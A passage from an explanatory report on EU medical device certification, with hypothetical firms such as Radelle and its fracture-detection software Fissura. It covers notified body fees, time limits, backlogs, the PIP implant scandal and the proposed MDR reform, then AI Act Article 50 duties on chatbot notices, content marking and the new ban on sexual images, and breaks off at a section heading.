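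Article 50 of the MDR requires notified bodies to publish their standard fees. They charge mostly by time, and rates of a few hundred euros an hour are common. If the review of Fissura's file took 100 hours at €300, it would cost €30,000, and Radelle would also pay for the audit and the yearly visits. Every extra round of questions adds hours. The fees matter because about two-thirds of the manufacturers counted in *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the notified bodies' European association Team-NB, are micro or small firms.

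Quotations have varied so much that manufacturers couldn't estimate their costs reliably, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026). The new rules apply from 25 February 2027 (Van Garsse, 2026, *New Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977 on Uniform Requirements for Conformity Assessment*). Quotations will have to list audit and file review costs separately and include typical costs for later surveillance. If the estimate rises by more than 10%, the notified body must tell the manufacturer in advance and explain why.

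The regulation also sets a maximum time for each step before certification:

| Step | Who decides | What Radelle pays for | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and contract | Notified body and Radelle | Review of the application | 30 days |
| Quality system audit | Auditors | Auditors' time and travel | 120 days |
| File review | Technical and clinical reviewers | Reviewers' hours | 90 days |
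| Decision and certificate | The notified body's own employees | Staff time and certificate | 20 days |

The time limits for the audit and the file review each include the final review of the results. The audit and the file review run side by side, so the limits add up to about 170 days. Time the notified body spends waiting for Radelle's answers doesn't count toward the limits, and the whole process now usually takes more than a year.

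Some applications never get as far as a contract. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 52 notified bodies designated under the MDR. By the end of February 2026 they had refused 989 applications out of 31,902, or about 3%. They gave a breakdown for 524 reasons:

- 156 were outside the scope of the notified body's designation
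- 131 were incomplete applications
- 85 were errors about whether the product was a medical device, or about its class
- 30 were a lack of staff or other resources at the notified body
- 13 were the wrong conformity assessment procedure
- 109 were other reasons, such as unresolved defects or a customer who had stopped replying

So most of these refusals were for problems with the application, and few can have followed a full review that found the device unsafe. When a file has defects, the notified body normally asks the manufacturer to correct them.

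### The completeness check

Before reading the file closely, the notified body checks that it is complete. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 notified bodies estimated that at most half of their submissions were complete enough to review without asking for more documents. Only two put the share above 75%.

Team-NB's survey most likely shows that about two-thirds of notified bodies find no more than half of their submissions complete. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports a Team-NB statement that 65% of MDR files lack at least half of the required information. But the chart behind the 65% seems to count notified bodies, not files. The matching chart for laboratory tests has shares of 42%, 25%, 17% and 17%, which fit 12 notified bodies split 5, 3, 2 and 2.

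That is still a poor result, though it has improved. In 2021, 57% of the notified bodies in Team-NB's survey were in the lowest band, below 25%. By 2025, the share in that band had fallen to 23%.

Delays also come from how the file is put together. Team-NB's *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026) lists files in which reviewers can't find the information, files in several languages, and files that describe the device's purpose inconsistently. Sometimes the manufacturer has the right test report but forgets to include it. Team-NB asks for PDFs of no more than 100 MB, with a combined file name and folder path of no more than 160 characters.

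### The audit and the file review

The audit covers the company's quality management system, which is the set of procedures it uses to design, test and monitor its products. At Radelle, the auditors would look at how the developers approve a new version, how the company handles complaints from hospitals, and how it controls suppliers such as its cloud host. At least one auditor must have experience assessing the technology involved.

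Other specialists check Fissura's file against every applicable safety and performance requirement. Team-NB warns that a collection of test reports isn't enough, because the reviewer must be able to trace each risk to the test that addresses it. If Radelle lists metal implants as a possible cause of errors, the file should link that entry to tests on X-rays of patients with implants.

For software, the file must also describe the program's structure and list the components that other firms wrote. It must contain the test plans and results, including the scripts of automated tests, and evidence of protection against cyberattacks. Radelle may release Fissura with known bugs, but it must list them and justify leaving them in.

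Team-NB names four common weaknesses in files for AI devices. Applied to Fissura, they might look like this:

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer can't explain why the system gives a particular output | Radelle can't explain why Fissura marks a healthy wrist |
| The data are incomplete, badly labelled or unbalanced | Inexperienced doctors labelled the training X-rays |
| The claimed performance goes beyond the training data | Radelle trained Fissura on adults but sells it for children |
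| The manufacturer hasn't tested fairness for all patient groups | The file has no separate results for older women with brittle bones |

Team-NB doesn't say how often each weakness occurs, and the files are confidential, so outsiders can't measure it. Team-NB and an alliance of German notified bodies have produced a questionnaire that makers of AI devices can use to check their own files. The AI Act's requirements for these products will start to apply in August 2028.

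### Weak clinical evidence

The file's clinical evaluation must use evidence from patients to show that the device is safe and does what the manufacturer claims. It consists of a plan and a report. Team-NB's guidance discusses defects in clinical evaluations at length, and many of them start in the plan.

The intended purpose determines the risk class and how much evidence the manufacturer needs, but it is often vague or differs between documents. "Supports radiologists" could describe many kinds of tool, whereas Radelle can test the claim that a tool marks wrist fractures in adults for emergency doctors.

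Manufacturers also fail to describe the clinical benefit clearly. Saving money isn't a clinical benefit unless patients gain from it. In Team-NB's example, faster diagnosis can help a stroke patient, but treating more non-urgent patients to cut costs doesn't show a clinical benefit. Radelle therefore can't rely on Fissura saving radiologists' time. It would have to show, for example, that doctors miss fewer fractures when they use Fissura.

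The plan should also set the results the device must achieve, based on the alternatives available to patients. If emergency doctors already find most fractures unaided, meeting an accuracy target chosen without regard to their performance doesn't show that Fissura is acceptable.

Article 61(10) of the MDR lets manufacturers do without clinical data for some devices where it would be inappropriate, but not for implants or class III devices. Team-NB accepts this route only in exceptional cases, and a lack of clinical data isn't a reason to use it. For a simple scalpel, laboratory tests may be enough. Radelle makes a claim about diagnosis, so it needs clinical data.

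### Questions and the decision

When reviewers find a defect, they send a question or a formal finding of non-compliance, and the manufacturer answers with documents or changes the device. Manufacturers account for 58% of the total time in the 2025 edition of the Commission's survey, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.

Under the new rules, the notified body may normally pause the time limit to ask questions up to four times during the audit and four times during the file review. If defects remain after the fourth pause, it can't refuse the certificate just because it has no pauses left. It must continue to a decision, so a refusal should depend on the evidence.

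Staff who took no part in the assessment then review the results, and the notified body issues the certificate, with or without conditions, or refuses it. The people responsible for this decision must be the notified body's own employees, not contractors. Once it has the certificate, Radelle signs the declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on Fissura. Radelle remains legally responsible for the device.

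### Surveillance, changes and renewal

The auditors return at least once a year. The notified body has already read Radelle's only file, so its later reviews focus on what Radelle has learned from hospitals that use Fissura. It can look at the file again if doctors report a serious problem.

The rules on changes matter for AI because a manufacturer can retrain its model. Radelle must tell the notified body in advance about substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. If Fissura were in class III, Radelle would also need approval for any change that could affect the device's safety or performance, which retraining could easily do. About 30% of MDR applications in the Austrian institute's survey concerned changes to existing certificates.

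When renewing a certificate, some notified bodies have read only a few documents, and others have almost repeated the first assessment. From 2027 they must focus on changes to the device, updates to the risk analysis and experience since the last certificate.

### What a notified body can do to a manufacturer

If Radelle fails to correct a problem after certification, the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or restrict it, for example to X-rays of adults. It must record these measures, and any refusal, in Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, where authorities and other notified bodies can see them.

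Team-NB's 41 members withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025, up from 337 in 2023. The reasons include failed assessments, refused audits and uncorrected defects, but also companies closing, stopping production of a device or moving to another notified body. Team-NB doesn't break the total down by reason, so the number of certificates lost over a poor file is unknown.

A notified body can stop Radelle from putting more copies of Fissura on the market, but it can't fine anyone, and only a national authority can order Radelle to recall the copies hospitals already use. A notified body also has no power over a company that sells a device without applying for a certificate. It depends on manufacturers for income, and a manufacturer that dislikes its reviewer can take its next product to another notified body.

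### The PIP scandal

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants before French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance.

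The documents described the approved gel, so finding the fraud required comparing them with the implants or with PIP's purchases.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 after PIP had become insolvent. According to Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, she claimed that inspecting delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

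In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (C-219/15), under the law that preceded the MDR, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. National law determined whether patients could claim damages.

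French and German courts disagreed on whether TÜV Rheinland was liable to victims. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held the company liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's case later in 2017, but the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

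The PIP case is strong evidence that checking documents can miss a fraud. Critics take it as proof that companies shouldn't choose and pay their own inspectors, but it's weaker evidence that payment made TÜV Rheinland lenient, because PIP was also deceiving TÜV Rheinland. The payment system does create a bad incentive, though, because an auditor who arrives unannounced and asks for invoices annoys a paying customer. Under the old law, a notified body could usually skip such checks without breaking any rule.

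The EU replied first with stricter supervision of notified bodies in 2013, and then with the MDR. Several of its rules address the weaknesses that the scandal exposed:

- Notified bodies must make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and test samples against the technical file.
- For class III devices, they must check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials the manufacturer bought or made match the quantities in the finished devices.
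- The same lead auditor can't audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- The pay of managers and assessors can't depend on the results of assessments.
- Experts from the Commission and other member states take part in assessing a notified body before its designation.

The check on quantities is close to what Schmitt asked for. For Fissura, the nearest equivalent of PIP's fraud would be certifying one model and selling another. The file must identify the released version and explain how Radelle built it, so an unannounced auditor can compare that version with the one hospitals have.

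These reforms leave the manufacturer paying the notified body, and some of them may not last. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the MDR, including an end to the fixed five-year renewal cycle. *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the association of the German TÜV companies, warns that the plan would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association's members earn money from audits, but unannounced audits are also the reform that most directly responded to PIP. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the Commission's proposal.

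## Why did the medical device rules produce queues rather than fines?

A manufacturer whose technical file falls short usually has to wait, because the notified body withholds the certificate until the file improves. A device without a certificate would normally stay off the market, but most of the devices in the queue were already on sale under older EU rules. When notified bodies couldn't certify them in time, the EU extended the deadline rather than take the devices away from hospitals. Manufacturers in the queue could therefore keep selling lawfully without an MDR certificate, and authorities had no breach to fine. National authorities can fine manufacturers for other breaches, but governments don't have to publish those fines.

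### How the deadline moved from 2020 to 2028

Before the MDR, manufacturers certified their devices under two EU directives from 1990 and 1993. The MDR became law in 2017 and was to apply from 26 May 2020. Devices certified under the old directives, known as legacy devices, could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest. The EU then changed the dates three times.

| Decision | What changed | Reason |
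|---|---|---|
| Correction to the MDR, December 2019 | Self-declared devices that now need a notified body could stay on sale until May 2024 instead of May 2020 | Formally, an error in the text |
| Regulation (EU) 2020/561, April 2020 | The MDR would apply from 26 May 2021, a year later than planned | The pandemic |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/607, March 2023 | Legacy devices could stay on sale until December 2027 or December 2028 | Too few certificates and a risk of shortages |

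The pandemic delay gave manufacturers another year to renew old certificates, but no extra time to replace them, because the May 2024 deadline did not change. By late 2022 that deadline was unrealistic. Notified bodies had counted 25,034 valid old certificates in April 2022, and by October they had issued only 1,990 under the MDR. According to Reed Tech, two surveys that year indicated that the 36 notified bodies then designated wouldn't finish by May 2024. According to Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2023), the Commission's January 2023 proposal for more time also mentioned the pandemic's effect on clinical studies, audits and supply chains.

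Some old certificates expired before the new law took effect. In December 2022 the MDCG, the group of member state representatives, agreed that authorities could use Article 97 of the MDR in these cases. That article lets an authority give a company a reasonable period to end a breach, so a manufacturer could keep selling while a notified body assessed its device.

The 2023 law gives higher-risk devices, such as most implants, until 31 December 2027, and the others until 31 December 2028. DQS's *Regulation EU 2023/607 extension of the transitional period* lists the conditions:

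- The device still complies with the old directive and poses no unacceptable risk.
- Its design and intended purpose haven't changed significantly.
- The manufacturer had a quality management system that met the MDR by 26 May 2024.
- It had applied to a notified body by the same date.
- It had a signed contract with the notified body by 26 September 2024.

A manufacturer that missed one of the 2024 dates lost the extra time. The law didn't relax the rules on what the technical file must contain, according to a question-and-answer page republished by EUbusiness.

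These rules favour companies whose products were already on the market. Suppose a rival of Radelle, the maker of the fracture-detection program Fissura, has sold a similar program since 2019. Under the old rules, manufacturers could often put such software in class I and declare its compliance themselves. If the rival met the 2024 conditions, it can sell its program until the end of 2028 even if no notified body has read the file. Fissura is new, so Radelle can't sell it until it has a certificate. But the rival can't improve its program much, because a significant design change would end its extra time.

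### Applications, certificates and waiting times

The Austrian National Public Health Institute has continued a survey of notified bodies that the Commission began in 2021. The table shows running totals.

| Date | Notified bodies | MDR applications | MDR certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | – | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
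| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

One of the 53 bodies in the last row assesses only laboratory tests, which fall under a separate law. The latest totals are a little low because a few notified bodies changed their counting method during the year.

Growth in the number of certificates has slowed since 2024. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports a 45% increase in 2025, after two years in which the number doubled. Those are running totals, and yearly output looks worse. The totals from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, imply that its members issued about 4,800 MDR certificates in 2024 and 4,300 in 2025. The institute's figures, which cover all notified bodies, show a rise from about 5,200 in the year to February 2025 to 5,800 in the year to February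 2026. The two sources disagree on whether yearly output rose or fell, but neither shows the rapid growth of earlier years.

Waiting times haven't improved either. For manufacturers that need certificates for both their quality system and a particular product, 51% of notified bodies take 13 to 18 months from contract to certificate, 31% take 19 to 24 months and 10% take longer. A year earlier, 60% took 13 to 18 months and 29% took 19 to 24, according to IPN's summary. For a quality system certificate alone, which is what Radelle needs for a class IIb program, the most common answer is also 13 to 18 months.

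Manufacturers report longer waits than notified bodies do. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of 152 device manufacturers, with data to October 2025, a third of those that gave a figure for the double certificate said it took more than two years. Only 8% of notified bodies said so at the time. The two groups may be describing different cases, since the manufacturers volunteered for the survey and account for only about 4% of all applications. Companies with a bad experience may also be more likely to answer.

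The wait for a certificate is only part of the total time. In the same survey, 44% of manufacturers needed 6 to 12 months to prepare an application, and 42% then waited more than three months for a contract. Notified bodies said that about two-thirds of applications led to a contract within two months.

Refusals remain rare. Their total rose from 232 in October 2022 to 989 in February 2026, but applications roughly quadrupled in the same period. Three of the 152 manufacturers had received a refusal, and two of the four applications involved were refused because the notified body lacked the resources.

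### How long would the queue take to clear?

Subtracting the certificates and refusals from the applications leaves 13,899 applications without a result at the end of February 2026. Notified bodies issued 5,833 certificates in the preceding year. At that rate they would need about 2.4 years to clear this backlog, until July 2028, five months before the last deadline.

This calculation rests on four assumptions:

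1. Each application leads to one certificate. Some lead to several, so notified bodies have dealt with fewer applications than the certificate count suggests.
2. Manufacturers haven't withdrawn any applications. In fact some have, and the application total still includes them, so the real queue is shorter.
3. Notified bodies keep working at the same rate.
4. New applications don't delay the old ones. The total grew by 4,409 in the last year, so notified bodies would have to put the older cases first.

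The estimate also combines first certificates with changes to existing ones. About 9,700 of the applications are for such changes, and the certificate total includes the reissued versions. The queue for first certificates alone would take much longer to clear. About 12,500 first applications have no result, and notified bodies issued only about 2,350 first certificates in the last year. At that rate the queue would last 5.3 years, until the middle of 2031.

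That figure is probably too pessimistic, because a few notified bodies lowered their counts of first certificates in December 2025. The total fell by about 1,300 in two months. Adding the whole drop back raises the year's output to about 3,650 first certificates, and the queue would then last until the summer of 2029.

The second method is the better guide, because first applications make up about 90% of the queue. To finish by the end of 2028, notified bodies would have to issue about 4,400 first certificates a year. They may need to issue fewer, because the queue also shrinks when manufacturers give up on devices. If the queue still won't clear in time, the EU will probably face the same choice as in 2023, between losing devices and moving the deadline again.

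### Whose fault is the delay?

Manufacturers and their advisers mostly blame the regulatory system. Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, attributes the backlog to a shortage of notified bodies and complains of unpredictable delays and inconsistent interpretation. Gemmell heads regulatory affairs at InnoScot Health, a Scottish organisation that helps health workers develop products. Companies consulted by the Commission in 2025 complained of unpredictable timelines, disproportionate assessments and high costs, according to the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran (2025).

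Notified bodies cite incomplete and late files from manufacturers as causes of the queues. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of December 2025, 48 of the 52 notified bodies said manufacturers had asked to postpone sending their technical files. Twenty of those 48 said this affected more than half of their files, and 46 said it disrupted their schedules.

This can be consistent with the manufacturers' own survey, even though 80% of them said they generally met the deadlines agreed with their notified body. A manufacturer that asks for a later date, gets it and then meets it has kept its deadline, but the notified body has still lost a slot in its schedule.

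Capacity was a problem in the early years. In 2023, 20% of the manufacturers surveyed needed a contract with a notified body and didn't have one. By late 2025 that share had fallen to 7%, and 48 of the 52 notified bodies were taking new clients. Fewer than 6% of the reasons for refusal concerned a lack of staff or other resources. Waiting times haven't fallen as the number of notified bodies has risen, which suggests that a shortage of them is no longer the main cause.

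Notified bodies could still be short of clinical experts. At the end of 2025, those for medical devices and laboratory tests had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff working on assessments, but only 854 of those had relevant clinical expertise. A manufacturer could wait for a doctor to read its clinical evaluation even when the notified body had auditors available.

The postponements probably contributed to the queues. Between February and June 2024, around the May deadline, the number of applications rose by 5,563, the largest increase between any two surveys, compared with about 450 between October 2024 and February 2025. Many manufacturers seem to have applied because they had to, and then had until 2027 or 2028 to finish their files. At the end of 2025, 22 notified bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved to the MDR all the devices they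 wanted to keep.

The surveys can't show whether the files are incomplete because manufacturers are careless or because the demands are unclear. One manufacturer said it had to rewrite dozens of documents repeatedly, even during the application. A maker of laboratory tests reported getting more than 50 questions in the first round, with 20 working days to answer them. Giving the same file to several notified bodies and comparing their questions would be a better test, but the surveys contain only each side's own account.

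### Withdrawn devices and small firms

Many manufacturers have responded to the cost by offering fewer products. Of the 152 in the survey, 73 (48%) had stopped making, marketing or supplying some devices in the EU since 2021. The table shows the five most common reasons and, for comparison, recalls or safety concerns. A company could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Companies |
|---|---|
| Revenue doesn't justify the cost of approval under the MDR | 46 |
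| Low sales | 37 |
| Low profitability | 19 |
| An updated or new product will replace the device | 16 |
| The device is at the end of its life cycle | 14 |
| Recalls or safety concerns | 1 |

RAPS also mentions a study for the Commission by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges because of the new rules.

These figures don't show how many patients lost a treatment. Companies drop old products under any rules, and a hospital can often buy a similar device from someone else. Five of the 73 companies said that devices for rare conditions or small groups of patients were affected, and substitutes for these are the hardest to find. Not every withdrawal is a failure of the law, however. One company gave up bioabsorbable screws and plates for bone surgery because it didn't have enough clinical data for every combination of patient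 and operation. It called the requirement disproportionate, but EU lawmakers wanted better clinical evidence for this kind of implant.

About 90% of notified bodies' clients are small or medium-sized firms, and many of the costs don't shrink with sales. The median manufacturer in the survey spent €50,000 on its first quality system certificate, including €32,500 paid to the notified body, and then €30,000 a year to keep it. If Radelle paid the same and the yearly costs began in the second year, Fissura's certificate would cost €170,000 over five years. A large company could spread that over dozens of products, but Radelle has only one. The survey doesn't break down withdrawals by company size, so it can't show whether small firms have dropped more devices.

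### Fines, inspections and health apps

The national penalties under Article 113 of the MDR can be modest. In Germany the maximum administrative fine under the national device law is €30,000, less than the median manufacturer spent on its first quality system certificate. The authority can also confiscate the profit from a breach, and more serious violations are crimes that can lead to prison. But for most manufacturers, losing the right to sell is the larger financial threat.

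Nobody can count MDR fines the way the law firm CMS counts GDPR fines. Article 113 requires governments to tell the Commission their penalty rules, but not to publish individual penalties. Article 93 requires authorities to plan inspections and share a yearly summary of the results with each other through Eudamed, the EU's device database. The public is entitled only to a summary of a broader review that each country must carry out at least every four years. Some authorities may well fine manufacturers regularly without those fines appearing in any public total.

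Inspections matter most for ordinary class I devices, because a national inspector may be the first outsider to read the file. Article 93 lets national authorities inspect without notice, demand documents and take samples.

Health apps are a particular risk because the manufacturer initially chooses the device's class. A company that wrongly classifies a diagnostic app as class I avoids the queue, and no notified body will correct the mistake because none sees the file. About 15% of the legacy devices in the manufacturers' survey will need a notified body for the first time.

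Competitors may notice such a mistake before an inspector does. In June 2024 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled that an app for remote skin consultations, sold as a class I device, belonged in class IIa or higher. A rival company brought the case under German unfair competition law. A company that has paid for a certificate and waited more than a year for it has a strong reason to sue a rival that sells without one.

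### The reform proposed in December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the MDR. The repeated extensions had reduced the risk of shortages but couldn't solve the underlying problems, as Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* puts the reasoning. Several of the changes would reduce the notified bodies' workload:

- Certificates would normally have no expiry date. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, notified bodies would review them periodically instead, and set a time limit only in exceptional cases.
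- Surveillance audits could take place every two years instead of every year where this is justified, and notified bodies would read fewer technical files, as Casus Consulting's *MDR/IVDR Reform Proposal COM(2025)1023* (2026) explains.
- Some software, reusable surgical instruments and well-established technologies would move to a different risk class, in certain cases a lower one.
- A manufacturer could agree on a plan with its notified body for specific future changes, and then make them without prior notification, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. Radelle could use such a plan for retraining Fissura.
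- Manufacturers and notified bodies could discuss questions in a structured dialogue. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) notes that notified bodies haven't been able to give companies advice when questions arise.

Ending the fixed expiry date for certificates would remove the most predictable part of reviewers' workload. The 22 surveyed manufacturers that had renewed an MDR certificate hold 38 certificates that expire in 2026 and 66 that expire in 2028. Without the reform, renewals will compete with first applications for reviewers just as the deadlines for legacy devices arrive.

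The dialogue seems the most useful change for documentation because it addresses both sides' complaints. If Radelle could ask in advance which patients its clinical evidence must cover, it would be less likely to send an incomplete file. But a reviewer who has helped shape a file may judge it less strictly.

The reform isn't law yet. In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) expected adoption by that summer, but the member states didn't adopt their common position until 8 December, according to a TÜV-Verband statement that day. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a single text. TÜV-Verband welcomes some of the member states' changes but warns of fewer independent checks and weaker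 safety requirements for AI. It would rather reduce checks and costs only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety.

The new time limits for notified bodies come from the separate regulation that applies from 25 February 2027, so they don't depend on this reform. They allow about 140 days between contract and certificate, not counting the time a notified body spends waiting for answers.

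The limits should help modestly. In a case that lasts 18 months, or about 550 days, a notified body that accounts for 42% of the time, the average in the Commission's 2025 survey, uses about 230 days. Cutting this to 140 would save about three months, assuming the limits count calendar days and the manufacturer is no faster than before. Most of the remaining 15 months would be the manufacturer's own time, which the regulation does not limit.

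## What can national authorities enforce now under the AI Act, and what must wait?

National authorities can already fine a company for selling a banned AI system, offering a chatbot that passes as human, or publishing a deepfake without a label. They can't yet demand the Annex IV technical file, because the high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
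| First eight bans, such as emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Notices about chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes and some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, for newly launched systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
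| High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk rules for older systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

The Act's chapter on market surveillance has applied since 2 August 2026. Authorities can also use Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, to make a company hand over documents that show whether its product complies. They can therefore ask how a provider marks its images, although Article 50 doesn't require the provider to keep a file on this.

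### Notices for people and marks for machines

Some Article 50 duties fall on whoever uses an AI system with the public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop whose cameras read customers' emotions to choose which adverts to show them. The shop must put up a notice, even if another firm built the system. Budapest Bank, which Hungary's data protection authority fined for searching customer calls for signs of emotion, would have to give its callers the same notice today.

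Providers must do the marking, using a method that is effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as this is technically feasible. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions two exemptions: tools that only help with editing and don't substantially change the user's material, and systems legally authorised to detect or prevent crime.

A provider can attach signed metadata to an image to record that AI made it, but a screenshot loses that record. A watermark hidden in the pixels survives more kinds of copying, though not all. According to the law firm Bristows, no single technique meets every requirement, so the EU's code of practice calls for providers to combine several. The code has exceptions for free-form text and certain closed systems.

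Text is the hardest to mark because a short passage has little room for a hidden signal, and rewriting can remove it. In August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had explained how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. According to Yicai, OpenAI was using signed metadata and watermarks, which it had extended to audio, and described text as a later step. The marking duty already covers text, so an authority may soon have to decide how much the phrase "technically feasible" excuses.

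Systems on the market before 2 August had four extra months to start marking their output, so that providers could adapt without disrupting the market. The grace period covered only marking, so a chatbot from 2024 still had to identify itself as AI from August, and publishers had to label deepfakes from the same day. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that providers don't have to mark output that was already available before August. The law firm Morgan Lewis advised providers relying on the grace period to record their legal grounds in writing.

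If Tamis, the CV-ranking tool, interviews candidates through a chatbot, Cadrille has been required since August to tell them that they are talking to one. Unless an exemption applies, Cadrille must also make sure that the chatbot's text is marked as AI-generated, and it would probably depend on its language model supplier to do the marking. Article 50(2) doesn't bind model makers directly, but they may sign the marking part of the code, which would make this arrangement easier to prove.

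### The new ban on sexual images

The maximum fine for breaching the ban that started on 2 December is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for missing marks, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

The ban covers apps built to undress people in photographs and can also cover general image generators. A provider of a general tool breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without major technical changes, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The recitals to the Digital Omnibus list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering output and detecting abuse. Adequate measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

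The ban doesn't require a written record, but without dated test results, a provider under investigation will find it hard to show that its filters worked. OpenAI had a similar problem when it couldn't prove to the Italian data protection authority that it had chosen a legal basis before training.

### Large chatbots answer to the AI Office

The AI Office, not national authorities, supervises the best-known chatbots. Since 2 August it has had exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as is the case with ChatGPT and Claude. It also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines, so it enforces the ban on sexual images as it applies to Grok on X.

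The rule about providers that build both the model and the system has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, along with certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. They also supervise companies that only use a chatbot, unless the company belongs to the same group as the provider.

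If the Italian market surveillance authority found that ChatGPT's images had no marks, it would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request through its national contact point. The AI Office would then have up to four months to say whether it would act. The new rules include nothing like the urgent national bans that Article 66 of the GDPR allows, so the market surveillance authority could not temporarily ban ChatGPT under the AI Act, though Italy's data protection authority could still do so under the GDPR.

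For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy or seal records, and order a company to keep its documents. It can end a case by making a company's promises binding, and reopen it if the company breaks them or gave misleading information. It must publish these decisions and its findings of non-compliance, naming the company. National authorities must report their fines to the Commission every year, but the Act doesn't require them to publish each one, so outsiders may find national AI fines as hard to count as fines under the MDR.

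That leaves national authorities with companies like Cadrille, which build on someone else's model, and with the many shops, publishers, banks and public bodies that use AI. Most will be much smaller than OpenAI. For a missing mark or chatbot notice, Cadrille would face a maximum fine of €1.2 million.

### The code of practice and its signatories

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) has one part for providers, on marking and detection, and one for deployers, on labelling deepfakes and certain texts. Independent experts wrote it, and it was published on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before Article 50 applied, according to the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão. A company may sign either part but can't choose individual commitments within it.

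About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have found the code adequate for showing compliance. However, the European Parliament and the Council state in the Omnibus that such codes don't create a presumption of conformity. A signatory that follows the code has a strong argument that it complies, but an authority can still find a breach.

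A company commits no offence by not signing the code, but it then has to show that its own method works, and several national authorities may each judge that method separately. The European Commission warns such companies that they may receive more requests for information and have to compare their measures with the code's point by point. It expects them to be able to document how their measures meet Article 50. A small company that doesn't sign could end up writing something close to a technical file, but without the list of contents that Annex IV gives makers of high-risk systems.

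Publishers that rely on the labelling exemption for human-reviewed text have a similar problem. Bristows points out that deployers may need to set up the review before publication and name the responsible person or organisation. A newspaper probably has such procedures already, but a campaign group that publishes AI-written briefings may have to create them.

### Complaints and cases so far

No fine or formal case under Article 50 seems to have become public by early December 2026. There could be complaints that aren't public, since authorities don't have to announce them. The first GDPR fines came about four months after that law began to apply, and Article 50 has now applied for roughly as long. But the authorities enforcing the GDPR had already enforced older data protection laws for years.

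For the systems the AI Office supervises, the Commission has opened an online complaint form and a separate confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

National complaint routes are less complete. On 6 August, four days after the notice rules took effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark hadn't yet named a national supervisor. The rules applied in Denmark, but people there had no Danish authority to complain to.

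A violation of Article 50 is easier to spot than a missing record of processing. A customer may notice that a chatbot never identified itself, and a journalist can recognise an unlabelled deepfake of a politician. The machine-readable marks required on AI-generated content are harder to check because an outsider needs the right detection tool, so complaints about missing notices will probably come first.

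### Why the high-risk dates moved

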